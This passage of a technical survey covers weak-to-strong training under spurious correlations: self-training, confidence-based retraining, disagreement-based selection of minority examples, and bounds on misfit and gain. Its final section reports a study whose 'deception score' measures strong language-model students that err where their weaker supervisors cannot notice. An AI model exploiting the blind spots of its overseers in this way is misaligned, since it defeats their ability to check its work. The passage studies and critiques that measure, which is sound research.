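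The limit on initial reliance is strict, but self-training can succeed without meeting it, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary. In a simulation with normally distributed data, the spurious weights started at 0.33, so the added variance was at least 0.1. Self-training still reduced those weights to zero and raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5%.

Theorem 3.1 does not guarantee that the final classifier is accurate. Its loss ignores the sign of the score, so a classifier that gave the opposite answer to every input would also meet the theorem's conditions. A separate theorem does require a low starting error rate, and it shows that self-training reaches the best possible classifier in a simpler case, where the signal is a single normally distributed number for each class. In weak-to-strong training, the weak labels would have to supply the correct direction.

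### When self-training strengthens the spurious feature

Chen and colleagues construct two cases that violate the conditions. In one, the starting classifier ignores the signal, so w₁·x₁ is zero for every input. The model's confidence comes entirely from the spurious feature, and increasing that feature's weight always lowers the loss. A supervisor that classifies birds only by their background would be a starting classifier of this kind.

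In the other case, w₂ grows even though the starting loss is low. Most inputs have very confident and correct signal scores, and a few have scores near zero. Suppose 95% of inputs have a signal score of 10, the other 5% have a score of 0, and the spurious part again adds or subtracts 1. The spurious part raises the loss by about 0.00002 on average for inputs with a score of 10, and lowers it by 0.63 for inputs with a score of 0. After weighting by each set's share of the inputs, the decrease is more than 1,000 times as large as the increase, so w₂ grows.

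The imbalance here is between clear and unclear signals. The unsure inputs are not a minority group in the usual sense, because the spurious feature contradicts the label in half of all the target data. This resembles the shortcut saturation that Chou and Hoang observed, where confidently correct examples stop affecting training. Here, though, the remaining examples have no true labels to correct the model. The theorem rules this case out by requiring clusters whose density changes gradually, so that some inputs fall between very confident and very unsure.

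### Colored digits and photographs of celebrities

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on multilayer neural networks. In their colored version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit's shape is the signal and its color is the spurious feature. For the ten-digit task, each digit had its own range of colors in most labeled images, while color was random in the unlabeled images. In a second task, they grouped the digits into 0–4 and 5–9.

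In another experiment, a network learned to predict gender from photographs in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The labeled images contained 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so hair color predicted gender perfectly. The 57,000 unlabeled images had the natural mixture of hair color and gender. The table shows accuracy on new target images.

| Task | How often the spurious feature followed the label in the labeled data | Before self-training | After self-training |
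|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Two groups of digits | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| Gender (CelebA) | 100% | 81% | 88% |

The two rows for ten digits show how much self-training depends on the starting classifier. Raising the correlation from 95% to 97% lowered the starting accuracy on the target data by 10 points, although the classifier trained at 97% was 98% accurate on data like its training data. Self-training then made that classifier worse.

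For the two groups of digits, the researchers tested the theory's mechanism by varying the color of each of 10,000 test images and recording how the network's scores changed. For 9,251 images, self-training made the average score more confident in the same direction and less sensitive to color, as the theory predicts. Self-training corrected 349 wrong answers and turned 86 right answers wrong. When an image's average score already favored the wrong answer, self-training could make the network more confident in that answer.

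The CelebA experiment departs from the theory in two ways. Blond hair is more common among women than men in the original photographs, so hair color in the unlabeled data was correlated with gender in the opposite direction from the labeled data, rather than independent of it. The researchers also kept the labeled data in the training loss. The gain of 7 points suggests that the method can work outside the exact conditions of the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test those conditions.

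### Fixed labels, renewed labels and balanced data

Chen and colleagues recommend self-training on large, diverse unlabeled data, because a feature that is uninformative there loses its weight. This seems to conflict with the finding of Liu and colleagues that students of a skewed supervisor gained less as their unlabeled data became more balanced. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
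|---|---|---|
| Labels for the unlabeled data | The model's own, renewed during training | The supervisor's, fixed |
| Start | A classifier trained on labeled data | A new final layer on a pretrained network |
| Models | One | A supervisor and a stronger student |
| What they compared | The model before and after self-training | Students trained on skewed and balanced data |

The last row resolves part of the conflict. A student can beat its supervisor on balanced data and still do better on skewed data. Chen and colleagues did not run self-training on skewed unlabeled data, so they did not measure the effect of balancing.

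The difference in labels probably explains most of the rest, as the linear model illustrates. Suppose the weights on the signal and the spurious feature start at 0.8 and 0.6, and an input with the true label +1 has a signal of 1 and a spurious value of −1.6. Its score is 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16, so the model labels it wrongly. The first training step is the same whether or not the labels will change later. If training shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.44, the score becomes about 0.2. Renewing the labels then gives the input the right label, so training on it favors the signal, whereas a fixed label stays wrong and pulls the model back toward the spurious feature. Given unlimited data and no limit on the size of its weights, a linear model trained on the fixed labels would return to the starting classifier, since no other linear rule fits all of them.

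Balancing the data therefore adds images that the supervisor labels wrongly if the labels are fixed and the supervisor is biased, but it removes the reward for using the spurious feature if the labels are renewed. Suppose the signal score is 1 for every input, and the background adds 0.5 when it agrees with the label and subtracts 0.5 when it doesn't. Without the background, the self-training loss is 0.368. If the background agrees in 95% of the data, using it lowers the loss to 0.242. If it agrees in half of the data, using it raises the loss to 0.415. Self-training on skewed data would tend to strengthen the shortcut, even from a good start.

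The quality of the starting model matters more when labels are renewed, because the model's mistakes become its next labels. The ten-digit experiments used the same kind of model, renewed labels and randomly colored unlabeled images, and differed mainly in the starting classifier, although the researchers also trained the worse one for only 50 passes through the data instead of 300. The supervisor from the earlier examples, with 40% accuracy on the minority, is right on only 68.5% of a balanced set, so a student that had already copied it might well get worse by training on its own answers.

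Having two models does not by itself create the conflict. A stronger student may have better features for the bird, so its own labels would start out better than the supervisor's, but it could also have better features for the background. No experiment compares a student with a copy of its supervisor under both fixed and renewed labels on data with a spurious feature.

Chen and colleagues relabeled the ten-digit data 3, 6 or 30 times over 300 passes in total, and compared this with relabeling after every step. Accuracy rose in every version, and relabeling after every step reached a higher accuracy in the same time. This favors frequent relabeling, but they did not test labels that stayed fixed throughout.

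The closest test in weak-to-strong training comes from Liu and colleagues, who used the auxiliary confidence loss on Waterbirds as a baseline for their own retraining method. Subtracting their published differences gives the mean relative improvement of the auxiliary loss over fixed weak labels:

| Supervisor's data | Unlabeled data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Balanced | +1.8% | +28.7% |
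| Balanced | Skewed | +1.1% | +6.2% |

The worst group improved much more in the setting where fixed labels contain the most minority errors, as we would expect if renewing the labels caused the improvement. The supervisors, students and images were the same with and without the auxiliary loss, so the change in the loss must have caused the improvement, but label renewal may not account for all of it. The loss also keeps part of the weak label and pushes the student toward confident answers, and the researchers chose its weight α by trying four values. The figures come from a selected set of model pairs on one image set.

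No experiment has yet isolated the cause of the conflict. Doing so would require training the same students on both fixed and renewed labels while raising the minority share of the unlabeled data. If renewal is the cause, then as the minority share grows, worst-group accuracy should fall with fixed labels and rise with renewed ones, but only for students that start with enough weight on the bird.

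## Retraining on the examples the student is most confident about

Unlike the auxiliary confidence loss and self-training, which change the labels as the student learns, Enhanced-W2S keeps the weak labels and trains the student a second time on only some of them. Liu and colleagues compared this retraining method with the auxiliary loss. It needs no group labels for the training images. In one of the two settings they tested, the second round leaves out almost the whole minority group, but the student still improves on that group.

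### The procedure

1. Fine-tune the student on all the weak labels in the ordinary way.
2. Measure how unsure the student is about each image by the entropy of its prediction, and keep the fraction *p* of images with the lowest entropy. If a student choosing between two answers gives one of them probability *s*, the entropy is −*s* ln *s* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *s*). This is 0.69 when *s* is 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%.
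3. Retrain the student on the weak labels of the images it kept, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy.

Step 2 selects images using only the student's confidence, but step 3 retrains on the supervisor's labels. The kept images can therefore include some where the student is sure of one answer and the weak label gives the other. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes the student most heavily on these images, which is harmful if the weak label is wrong.

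Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed the milder loss in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. If *f* is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, the loss is

GCE = (1 − *f*^*q*) / *q*

where *q* is between 0 and 1. When *q* is close to 0, *f*^*q* is approximately 1 + *q* ln *f*, so the loss approaches −ln *f*, which is ordinary cross-entropy. When *q* is 1, the loss is 1 − *f* and can never exceed 1.

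Training depends on how far each example moves the student. With two classes, this step is proportional to 1 − *f* for cross-entropy and to *f*^*q* × (1 − *f*) for the generalized loss. The table compares the two at *q* = 0.7, one of the values Liu and colleagues tried.

| Student's probability for the weak label | Cross-entropy | GCE | Step with cross-entropy | Step with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
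| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

With cross-entropy, a label the student considers 5% likely moves the student 9.5 times as far as one it considers 90% likely. With the generalized loss, those two labels have nearly the same effect, and a label the student considers 1% likely has less effect than either.

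A larger *q* protects better against wrong labels but slows learning. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network to classify small photographs into 100 categories with the loss at *q* = 1, its accuracy never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes. Their theory of robustness also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A supervisor that relies on the background violates this assumption, because its errors among waterbirds fall mainly on those photographed on land.

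The loss gives less weight to labels that the student contradicts, whether or not those labels are correct. If the student classifies images by their background, it contradicts correct labels for minority images, so the loss gives those less weight too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers saw this loss amplify bias when they used it with true labels. They argue that its role is different here because the labels are weak and the student is confident about the images.

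### Results and ablations

Liu and colleagues tried the method in two settings. In one, the supervisor learned from balanced data and the unlabeled data had the original skew. In the other, the supervisor learned from skewed data and the unlabeled data were balanced. Average accuracy improved over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 combinations of image set, setting and model pair, with relative changes from −3.5% to +24.1%. The 70 combinations exclude pairs in which neither model was consistently the stronger one.

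Averaged over both settings, worst-group accuracy improved by a relative 21.14% on Waterbirds, 3.81% on BFFHQ and 7.73% on BG-COCO. The table shows the results for each setting.

| Image set | Balanced supervisor: average | Balanced supervisor: worst group | Skewed supervisor: average | Skewed supervisor: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.32% | 10.12% | 7.72% | 32.15% |
| BFFHQ | 5.52% | 4.06% | 3.12% | 3.57% |
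| BG-COCO | 10.51% | 11.76% | 4.50% | 3.71% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.23% | – | 11.23% | – |

The 32.15% improvement is an outlier. The other five worst-group improvements are between 3.57% and 11.76%. For a student that starts at 60%, a relative improvement of 3.57% is only about two percentage points.

The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn. In one test they replaced the generalized loss with ordinary cross-entropy, and in the other they retrained on all the unlabeled images instead of only the confident ones. The next table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy the full method gained over each reduced version.

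| Image set | Over cross-entropy: balanced supervisor | Over cross-entropy: skewed supervisor | Over using all images: balanced supervisor | Over using all images: skewed supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.15 | 2.39 | 3.57 | 8.58 |
| BFFHQ | 4.34 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 3.73 |
| BG-COCO | 3.79 | 1.46 | 6.26 | 5.44 |

Selection matters more than the loss when the supervisor is skewed, and the two matter about equally when it is balanced. The benefit of the loss is probably somewhat overstated, because the full method could choose ordinary cross-entropy whenever that scored best in tuning. It could therefore hardly do worse on the tuning data than the version limited to cross-entropy.

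The comparison with the auxiliary confidence loss covers only Waterbirds. Enhanced-W2S gave a larger relative improvement in worst-group accuracy than the auxiliary loss, by 3.88 percentage points with a balanced supervisor and 3.41 with a skewed one. In average accuracy, the differences were 5.22 and 5.90 points. With a skewed supervisor, the auxiliary loss achieved about nine tenths of Enhanced-W2S's worst-group improvement without discarding any images. The researchers tried four values of one setting for the auxiliary loss and at least nine combinations of two settings for their own method.

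### Why discarding the minority can help it

Many methods for dealing with spurious features look for minority examples and give them more weight, which makes sense with true labels. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose training images, compared random subsets of Waterbirds. Ordinary random subsets gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Random subsets with the same group mixture as the paper's own selection, in which 18.8% of images showed a bird on a mismatched background, gave 63.7%.

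Liu and colleagues found something close to the opposite when the supervisor was skewed and the unlabeled data were balanced. They plotted the student's entropy on three image sets, with two model pairs for each. Almost all the images with the lowest entropy came from the majority group, and both the supervisor and the student had nearly always labeled them correctly.

The earlier supervisor, which is right on 97% of the majority and 40% of the minority, would mislabel 2,273 images (31.5%) in a balanced set of 7,216, and 2,165 of those would be in the minority. If the student is retrained on only the 2,886 images (40%) on which it is most confident, and 95% of them belong to the majority, only about 169 of the kept labels (5.9%) are wrong, even if the labels in each group are no more accurate than before. This selection also discards nearly all of the 1,443 correct minority labels, but they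 are worth losing because, across all minority images, the labels matched the background more often than the bird, by three to two.

The remaining images, however, do not teach the student to prefer the bird, because on majority images the bird and the background both predict the label. Which one the student uses depends on its pretrained features. Liu and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network, and a linear classifier trained on such images uses each feature roughly in proportion to its strength. It classifies minority images correctly only if the bird feature is stronger than the background feature. The method therefore depends on the student's features already separating the classes well.

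A student that used only the bird would be about as confident on minority images as on majority ones, and so would a student that used only the background. A large difference in confidence before retraining therefore suggests that the student uses both and is unsure when they conflict. The method has the most to remove in this case.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit by their theory, in which a student of a skewed supervisor gains more as the minority share of its unlabeled data falls toward the supervisor's. But confident selection both lowers the minority share and removes wrong labels, so the results don't show which matters. *Mind the Tail* controlled for group mixture by drawing random subsets with the same mixture as its own selection. A similar test of Enhanced-W2S could compare the confident subset with two random subsets, one with the same group mixture and one with the same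 share of wrong labels. In *Mind the Tail*, choosing easy images within fixed group quotas gave 64.0%, almost the same as choosing at random. Any benefit of confidence in weak-to-strong training beyond its effect on group mixture might therefore come from avoiding wrong labels.

The improvement with a balanced supervisor is harder to explain. Most weak labels are then correct and minority images are scarce, so discarding minority images removes the evidence against the shortcut. According to Chou and Hoang's account of shortcut saturation, those few exceptions move a model from the shortcut to the true rule. Yet selecting confident images raised worst-group accuracy by 2.75 to 6.26 points in this setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident images show all the relevant features clearly, which keeps the student from depending on any one of them. This explanation remains untested because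 they plotted the make-up of the confident images only for the skewed supervisor.

### What the tuning required

The researchers chose *p* from five values between 0.2 and 1 and *q* from 0, 0.2 and 0.7. They excluded the combination *p* = 1, *q* = 0, because it is the same as ordinary weak-to-strong training. When the supervisor was skewed and the unlabeled data balanced, they limited *p* to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 to emphasize filtering out minority images.

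To apply that restriction, a developer would have to know that the supervisor was biased and that the unlabeled data were more balanced than the supervisor's training data. The right limit also depends on the minority share. In a balanced set, only half of the images belong to the majority, so at *p* = 0.6 at least a sixth of the kept images must come from the minority.

Tuning also requires labeled examples. Where an experiment needed validation data, Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of their test images, which have true labels and are balanced across groups. That gave them about 90 images per group for Waterbirds and 40 for BFFHQ. Building a balanced set requires knowing which group each image belongs to, so the method needs group labels for tuning, though not for training. A developer with about 360 balanced, correctly labeled images, as in Waterbirds, could also train on them directly,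 but the researchers did not compare their method with that option.

Without balanced validation data, tuning could easily choose the wrong settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that choosing models by their accuracy on validation data with the same spurious correlation led to consistently poor minority accuracy. Validating on weak labels would be no better, since a student that fails on the minority can match more of them than a student that is always right. *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations* proposes a way to choose models without group labels, using the losses of an ordinarily trained classifier. Nobody has yet combined that approach with Enhanced-W2S.

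### Where the method got worse

Average accuracy fell in three of the 70 combinations: by 1.37% for CLIP and MAE on BFFHQ, by 3.52% for DINOv2 and MAE on BG-COCO, and by 3.07% for ConvNeXt and MAE on BG-COCO. All three had a skewed supervisor and balanced unlabeled data. MAE alone doesn't explain the failures, because 11 of the 14 combinations with MAE in this setting improved, some by more than 20%.

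The design of the search made such losses more likely. Because *p* could not exceed 0.6, the method had to discard at least 40% of the images and could not fall back on the original student. A developer with good validation data could keep the original student whenever retraining made it worse. The researchers report average accuracy for every pair but worst-group accuracy for only one representative pair, CLIP and DINOv2, so retraining may have lowered worst-group accuracy for other pairs without this showing in the reported results.

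### Students that are confidently wrong

Selecting by confidence helps only if the student is unsure about the minority images it gets wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested something similar in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained standard classifiers on true labels for five data sets and let each one abstain when its confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more often, but the worst groups had disproportionately many high-confidence errors.

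On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy fell as the researchers kept only the more confident answers. On Waterbirds it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On a set of sentence pairs, keeping the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75% and in the second-worst from 77% to 95%. When the researchers instead used group labels to train models with similar accuracy in every group, dropping the less confident answers helped all groups. These models were not weak-to-strong students, but the results make it doubtful that high confidence reliably marks correct answers in a minority group.

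If a student is confidently wrong on much of the minority group, both parts of Enhanced-W2S can make the problem worse. The selection step keeps those images, and a supervisor that relies on the same feature will have mislabeled most of them, so the second round of training reinforces the error. Where the weak label is correct, the generalized loss reduces its effect. At *q* = 0.7, a correct label to which the student assigns 5% probability moves the student about an eighth as far as it would with cross-entropy.

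For example, one data set that Jones and colleagues used is for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. Suppose a supervisor and its student both rely on the tube, and the student is confident that patients without one have no fluid. Enhanced-W2S would then keep many X-rays of patients who have fluid but no tube, most of them labeled healthy. These patients may not have been treated yet.

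## Finding minority examples by comparing the two models

Selecting images by the student's confidence misses minority images that the student gets confidently wrong. Comparing the student's predictions with the supervisor's weak labels can help find them. When the two differ, at least one model is wrong, and a supervisor that relies on a shortcut is wrong much more often on minority images than on majority images. The images on which the models disagree should therefore include a high proportion of minority cases.

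If two models are right with probabilities *a* and *s* on a two-class task, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a fraction *a*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *a*) of the inputs. Take the earlier supervisor, which is right on 97% of the majority and 40% of the minority, and a student that is right on 98% and 75%. On the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, the expected counts are:

| | Majority | Minority | All |
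|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4,555 | 240 | 4,795 |
| Models disagree | 222 | 132 | 354 |
| Models disagree, student right | 134 | 108 | 242 |
| Models disagree, supervisor right | 88 | 24 | 112 |
| Models agree, both wrong | 3 | 36 | 39 |

Minority images make up 5% of the data but 37% of the disagreements between the two models. The student is right in 82% of the disagreements on minority images. However, comparing the models does not reveal the 36 minority images that both get wrong.

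The signal depends on the models making different mistakes. If the student makes exactly the supervisor's minority errors, the models disagree only on majority examples. Similar pretraining and long training on the weak labels both make shared errors more likely. The independent models in the table agree on 92.6% of the images, below the supervisor's accuracy of 94.15%. With ordinary fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues usually found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy, a sign of shared errors. But in a few settings where the auxiliary confidence loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, as it does in the table.

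Disagreement also does not show which model is right. If the student amplified the shortcut and got only 20% of the minority right, the minority would still make up 32% of the disagreements, but the student would be wrong in 73% of those minority disagreements.

### Comparing models when the labels are true

Researchers first used one model's failures to find minority examples when training on true labels. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. When color matched the digit in 99% of training images, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on images whose colors were unrelated to the digit, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. A network trained to name the color lost almost no accuracy. When the correlation was harmful, the network fitted the majority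 first, while its loss on the minority initially rose.

They therefore trained two networks at once. The first used generalized cross-entropy, which here strengthens the shortcut because it emphasizes examples the network already finds easy. The second used ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with each example weighted by

weight = CE(biased network) / (CE(biased network) + CE(second network))

If the biased network gives the true label a probability of 5% and the second network gives it 50%, the weight is 0.81. If the probabilities are 99% and 90%, the weight is 0.09. When color matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, accuracy on minority images was 28.2% with ordinary training and 63.5% with this method.

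*Just Train Twice* simplifies this to two training runs in sequence:

1. Train an identification model on all the examples in the ordinary way, but stop early, after *T* steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example from the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on this new set in the ordinary way.

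The researchers chose the *T* and λ that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photographs), CivilComments (online comments) and MultiNLI (sentence pairs). The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 67.9% |
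| *Learning from Failure* | 78.0% | 77.2% | 58.8% | 70.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| Robust training with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. By the published figures, about 46% of the set belonged to the minority and most of the rest were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the majority images from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the original set with another from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86%), so the group mixture mattered more than the particular images. Tuning for average rather than worst-group accuracy reduced the latter to 62.5%.

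The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this family of methods "be different" supervision, because the final model must differ from an intentionally biased one. The biased model can be very simple. Stromberg and colleagues use a linear classifier, penalize its weights so strongly that it keeps mainly the spurious features, and treat its errors as minority examples. A weak supervisor that relies on a shortcut already seems suited to detecting minority examples in this way.

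LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compare a fully trained network with an earlier version of itself. Without using labels, they select the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples on which the two differ most, then ask for the true labels of those examples. They fine-tune only the last layer of the fully trained network on these examples, balanced by class. The table gives worst-group accuracy and the worst group's share of the data.

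| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training only | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer fine-tuned on random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Last layer fine-tuned on disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer retrained with group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| Worst group's share of held-out data | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
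| Worst group's share of disagreements | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

Disagreement selected more of the worst group on every benchmark, but by only one or two percentage points on CelebA and MultiNLI. Random examples did nearly as well on Waterbirds and slightly better on CivilComments. The network in the first row had already trained on all the held-out examples with their labels, so extra labels cannot explain the improvement. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the last layer separately on examples kept out of the earlier training.

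LaBonte and colleagues also prove that disagreement is larger in the minority group under simple assumptions. They assume that each model's score is a weighted sum of a core and a spurious feature, and that the two weights have the same total in both models. The model that relies more on the spurious feature must then rely less on the core feature. These two differences partly cancel on a majority example and add up on a minority example, whichever model relies more on the spurious feature. But a student with better features might put more weight on the core feature and the same weight on the spurious one. Its scores would then differ from the supervisor's by the same amount in both groups.

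### What wrong labels do to these methods

When a model misclassifies a training example, the example may belong to the minority or its label may be wrong. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, found that on Waterbirds and CelebA, flipping 10% of the labels impaired methods that emphasize high-loss examples. As with robust training, mislabeled majority images look like exceptions to the shortcut. At that noise level, an identification model that used only the background would misclassify about 672 Waterbirds images, and about 456 of them would have wrong labels.

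Oh and colleagues instead oversample the images on which a model is most uncertain. They train this identification model with a noise-resistant loss to keep it from memorizing wrong labels, and they discourage overconfidence. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that wrong labels are no more common among highly uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but are more common among high-loss examples. The proof requires every label to have the same chance of being wrong. A supervisor that mislabels 60% of the minority and 3% of the majority violates that condition, so if the student is uncertain about minority images, the method would oversample the images whose labels are most often wrong.

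### Upweighting, dropping or checking the disagreements

In weak-to-strong training, a student "misclassifies" a training image when it disagrees with the image's weak label. The student is often right, and in the example 242 of the 354 disputed weak labels (68%) are wrong. *Just Train Twice* would give these images more weight but keep their weak labels, which would reinforce the supervisor's errors.

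Developers could also drop the disputed images or pay a person for trusted labels on them. The table compares the options using the same counts and an upweighting factor of 20. The last column assumes that the student exactly repeats the supervisor's errors on the minority group.

| Use of the disagreements | Wrong labels, all images | Correct minority labels | Correct minority labels if the student copies |
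|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 40% | 40% |
| Upweight, keeping weak labels | 42% by weight | 20% by weight | 40% |
| Drop | 0.9% | 67% | 40% |
| Replace with trusted labels | 0.8% | 85% | 40% |

A factor of 34 or more would put over half of the total weight on wrong labels. If the errors were spread evenly over both kinds of bird, even a student that used only the bird would then learn the wrong names. Nobody appears to have tested upweighting in weak-to-strong training. Enhanced-W2S does the opposite in its second round, where its loss reduces the influence of weak labels that the student contradicts.

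Dropping the disputed images removes more than half of the minority, but it makes the labels that contradict the background shortcut much more accurate. Before dropping, there are about 233 such labels, and only 96 are correct. Afterward, 75 remain, and 72 are correct. If the models' errors are independent, most of the remaining minority labels are correct whenever the two models' minority accuracies add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 115%. The developer would then need to train a fresh copy of the student, since the original agrees with every remaining label.

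The closest weak-to-strong tests of dropping examples used confidence, instead of disagreement between the two models, to decide which to drop. Liu and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy by keeping the images on which the student was most confident. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) kept only the weak labels that were both correct and confident, a stricter filter than a developer could apply without true labels. This did not reduce the errors under study, which were on cases that the student understood and the supervisor did not. But the students were also learning a second, conflicting goal, so the result may not carry over to spurious features.

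Trusted labels help most in the example, and comparing the models greatly reduces how many are needed. Checking 354 random images would find about 21 of the supervisor's errors, while checking the 354 images on which the models disagree would find 242. The closest evidence comes from LaBonte and colleagues, but they compared two versions of one network that had learned from true labels. No one has yet reported a test with a weak supervisor and a stronger student on data with a spurious feature. Such a test should also check some randomly chosen images, because they are the only way to detect errors that both models make.

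### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate a student's improvement directly to its disagreement with the supervisor. They study tasks where the answer is a number and error is the average squared difference. The student's misfit is the average squared difference between its answers and the weak labels. Their main theorem says that

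student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The proof treats each model as a point, with squared distance measuring how much two models differ. The functions available to the student form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also in the set. The truth lies in this set, and the student is the point in it closest to the supervisor. Moving the student slightly toward the truth keeps it in the set, so it cannot get closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows as in Pythagoras's theorem. For a student that trains only a linear last layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

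The gain closely matched the misfit in simulations and in predictions of three molecular properties, such as solubility. The theorem also suggests choosing the supervisor whose error minus the misfit is smallest. On one of the molecular data sets, this rule picked the best of eight students, although that student's error was 1.07 rather than the predicted 0.90, presumably because its features could not represent the truth exactly.

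The result relating misfit to gain requires that the student be able to represent the true function. When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much worse the student did than its supervisor instead of how much better. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. Its version for student models that do not form a convex set includes an extra error term.

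These quantities are averages over all inputs, so they do not show which group gains. Suppose the models estimate a bird's length from photographs, and the student's features determine the true length but do not distinguish dim majority photographs from minority ones. The student then learns the supervisor's average error over both kinds of photograph.

| Photographs | Share | Supervisor's error (cm) | Student's error (cm) |
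|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, good light | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Majority, dim light | 10% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Minority | 5% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The average squared error falls from 1.0125 to 0.9375, and the gain of 0.075 equals the misfit, as the theorem requires. But the minority's squared error rises from 2.25 to 6.25, even though two thirds of the misfit comes from the minority. The theorem would apply to the minority separately only if the student had been fitted to the minority alone.

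With two classes, the corresponding calculation for accuracy is exact in every group. The student's gain over the supervisor is the share of inputs on which only the student is right, minus the share on which only the supervisor is right. In the earlier example, the gain for the minority is (108 − 24)/240, or 35 points. The disagreement rate therefore limits the size of any gain or loss, but telling a gain from a loss requires true labels.

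### Errors on cases the supervisor does not know

Yang and colleagues asked whether students tend to fail on cases where their supervisors cannot notice. The supervisors and students were language models ranging from versions of GPT-2 to Mistral-7B and Llama 3, and the task was to pick the less harmful of two answers. They counted a model as "knowing" a test case if, after training on true labels, it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 75%.

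They trained each student twice, once on weak labels alone and once with a conflicting goal added. In one version, the added goal rewarded harmful choices, and in the other it was to be helpful. The "deception score" is the share of cases that the student knew and the supervisor did not, among those the student got right only when trained without the conflicting goal.

The scores in the first experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Some increase would occur by chance, because a larger gap also means more cases that only the student knows. But with the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of such cases.

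Despite its name, the score measures only where the errors fall, not intent. In the first version of the experiment, the loss function may explain part of the pattern. Whenever the student already leans toward the harmful answer, the loss adds a half-weight penalty that pushes it toward that answer. If the supervisor gives the correct answer to an example with probability *w*, a student that leans toward the harmful answer settles at a probability of *w*/1.5 for the correct one. This is below 50% only if *w* is below 75%, which is also the cutoff for counting the supervisor as knowing the answer. The loss can therefore hold the student at a wrong answer on exactly the cases the supervisor does not know, even if the student detects nothing about its supervisor. The pattern also appeared when the weak labels carried no probabilities, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

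Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without any conflicting goal by comparing students trained on weak labels with students trained on true ones. They acknowledge that the supervisor's wrong labels may explain the pattern, since a stronger student knows more of the cases that the supervisor mislabels. For example, a student might be able to recognize a gull on a lawn but learn from a supervisor that classifies birds by their background. If the student adopts the weak label, the two models agree, and comparing them does not identify the gull as a minority example.

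The deception scores fell, but not to zero, when an intermediate model learned from the supervisor and then labeled data for the final student. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model had learned some cases that the original supervisor had not.

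## Rare cases in which an answer looks good but is not

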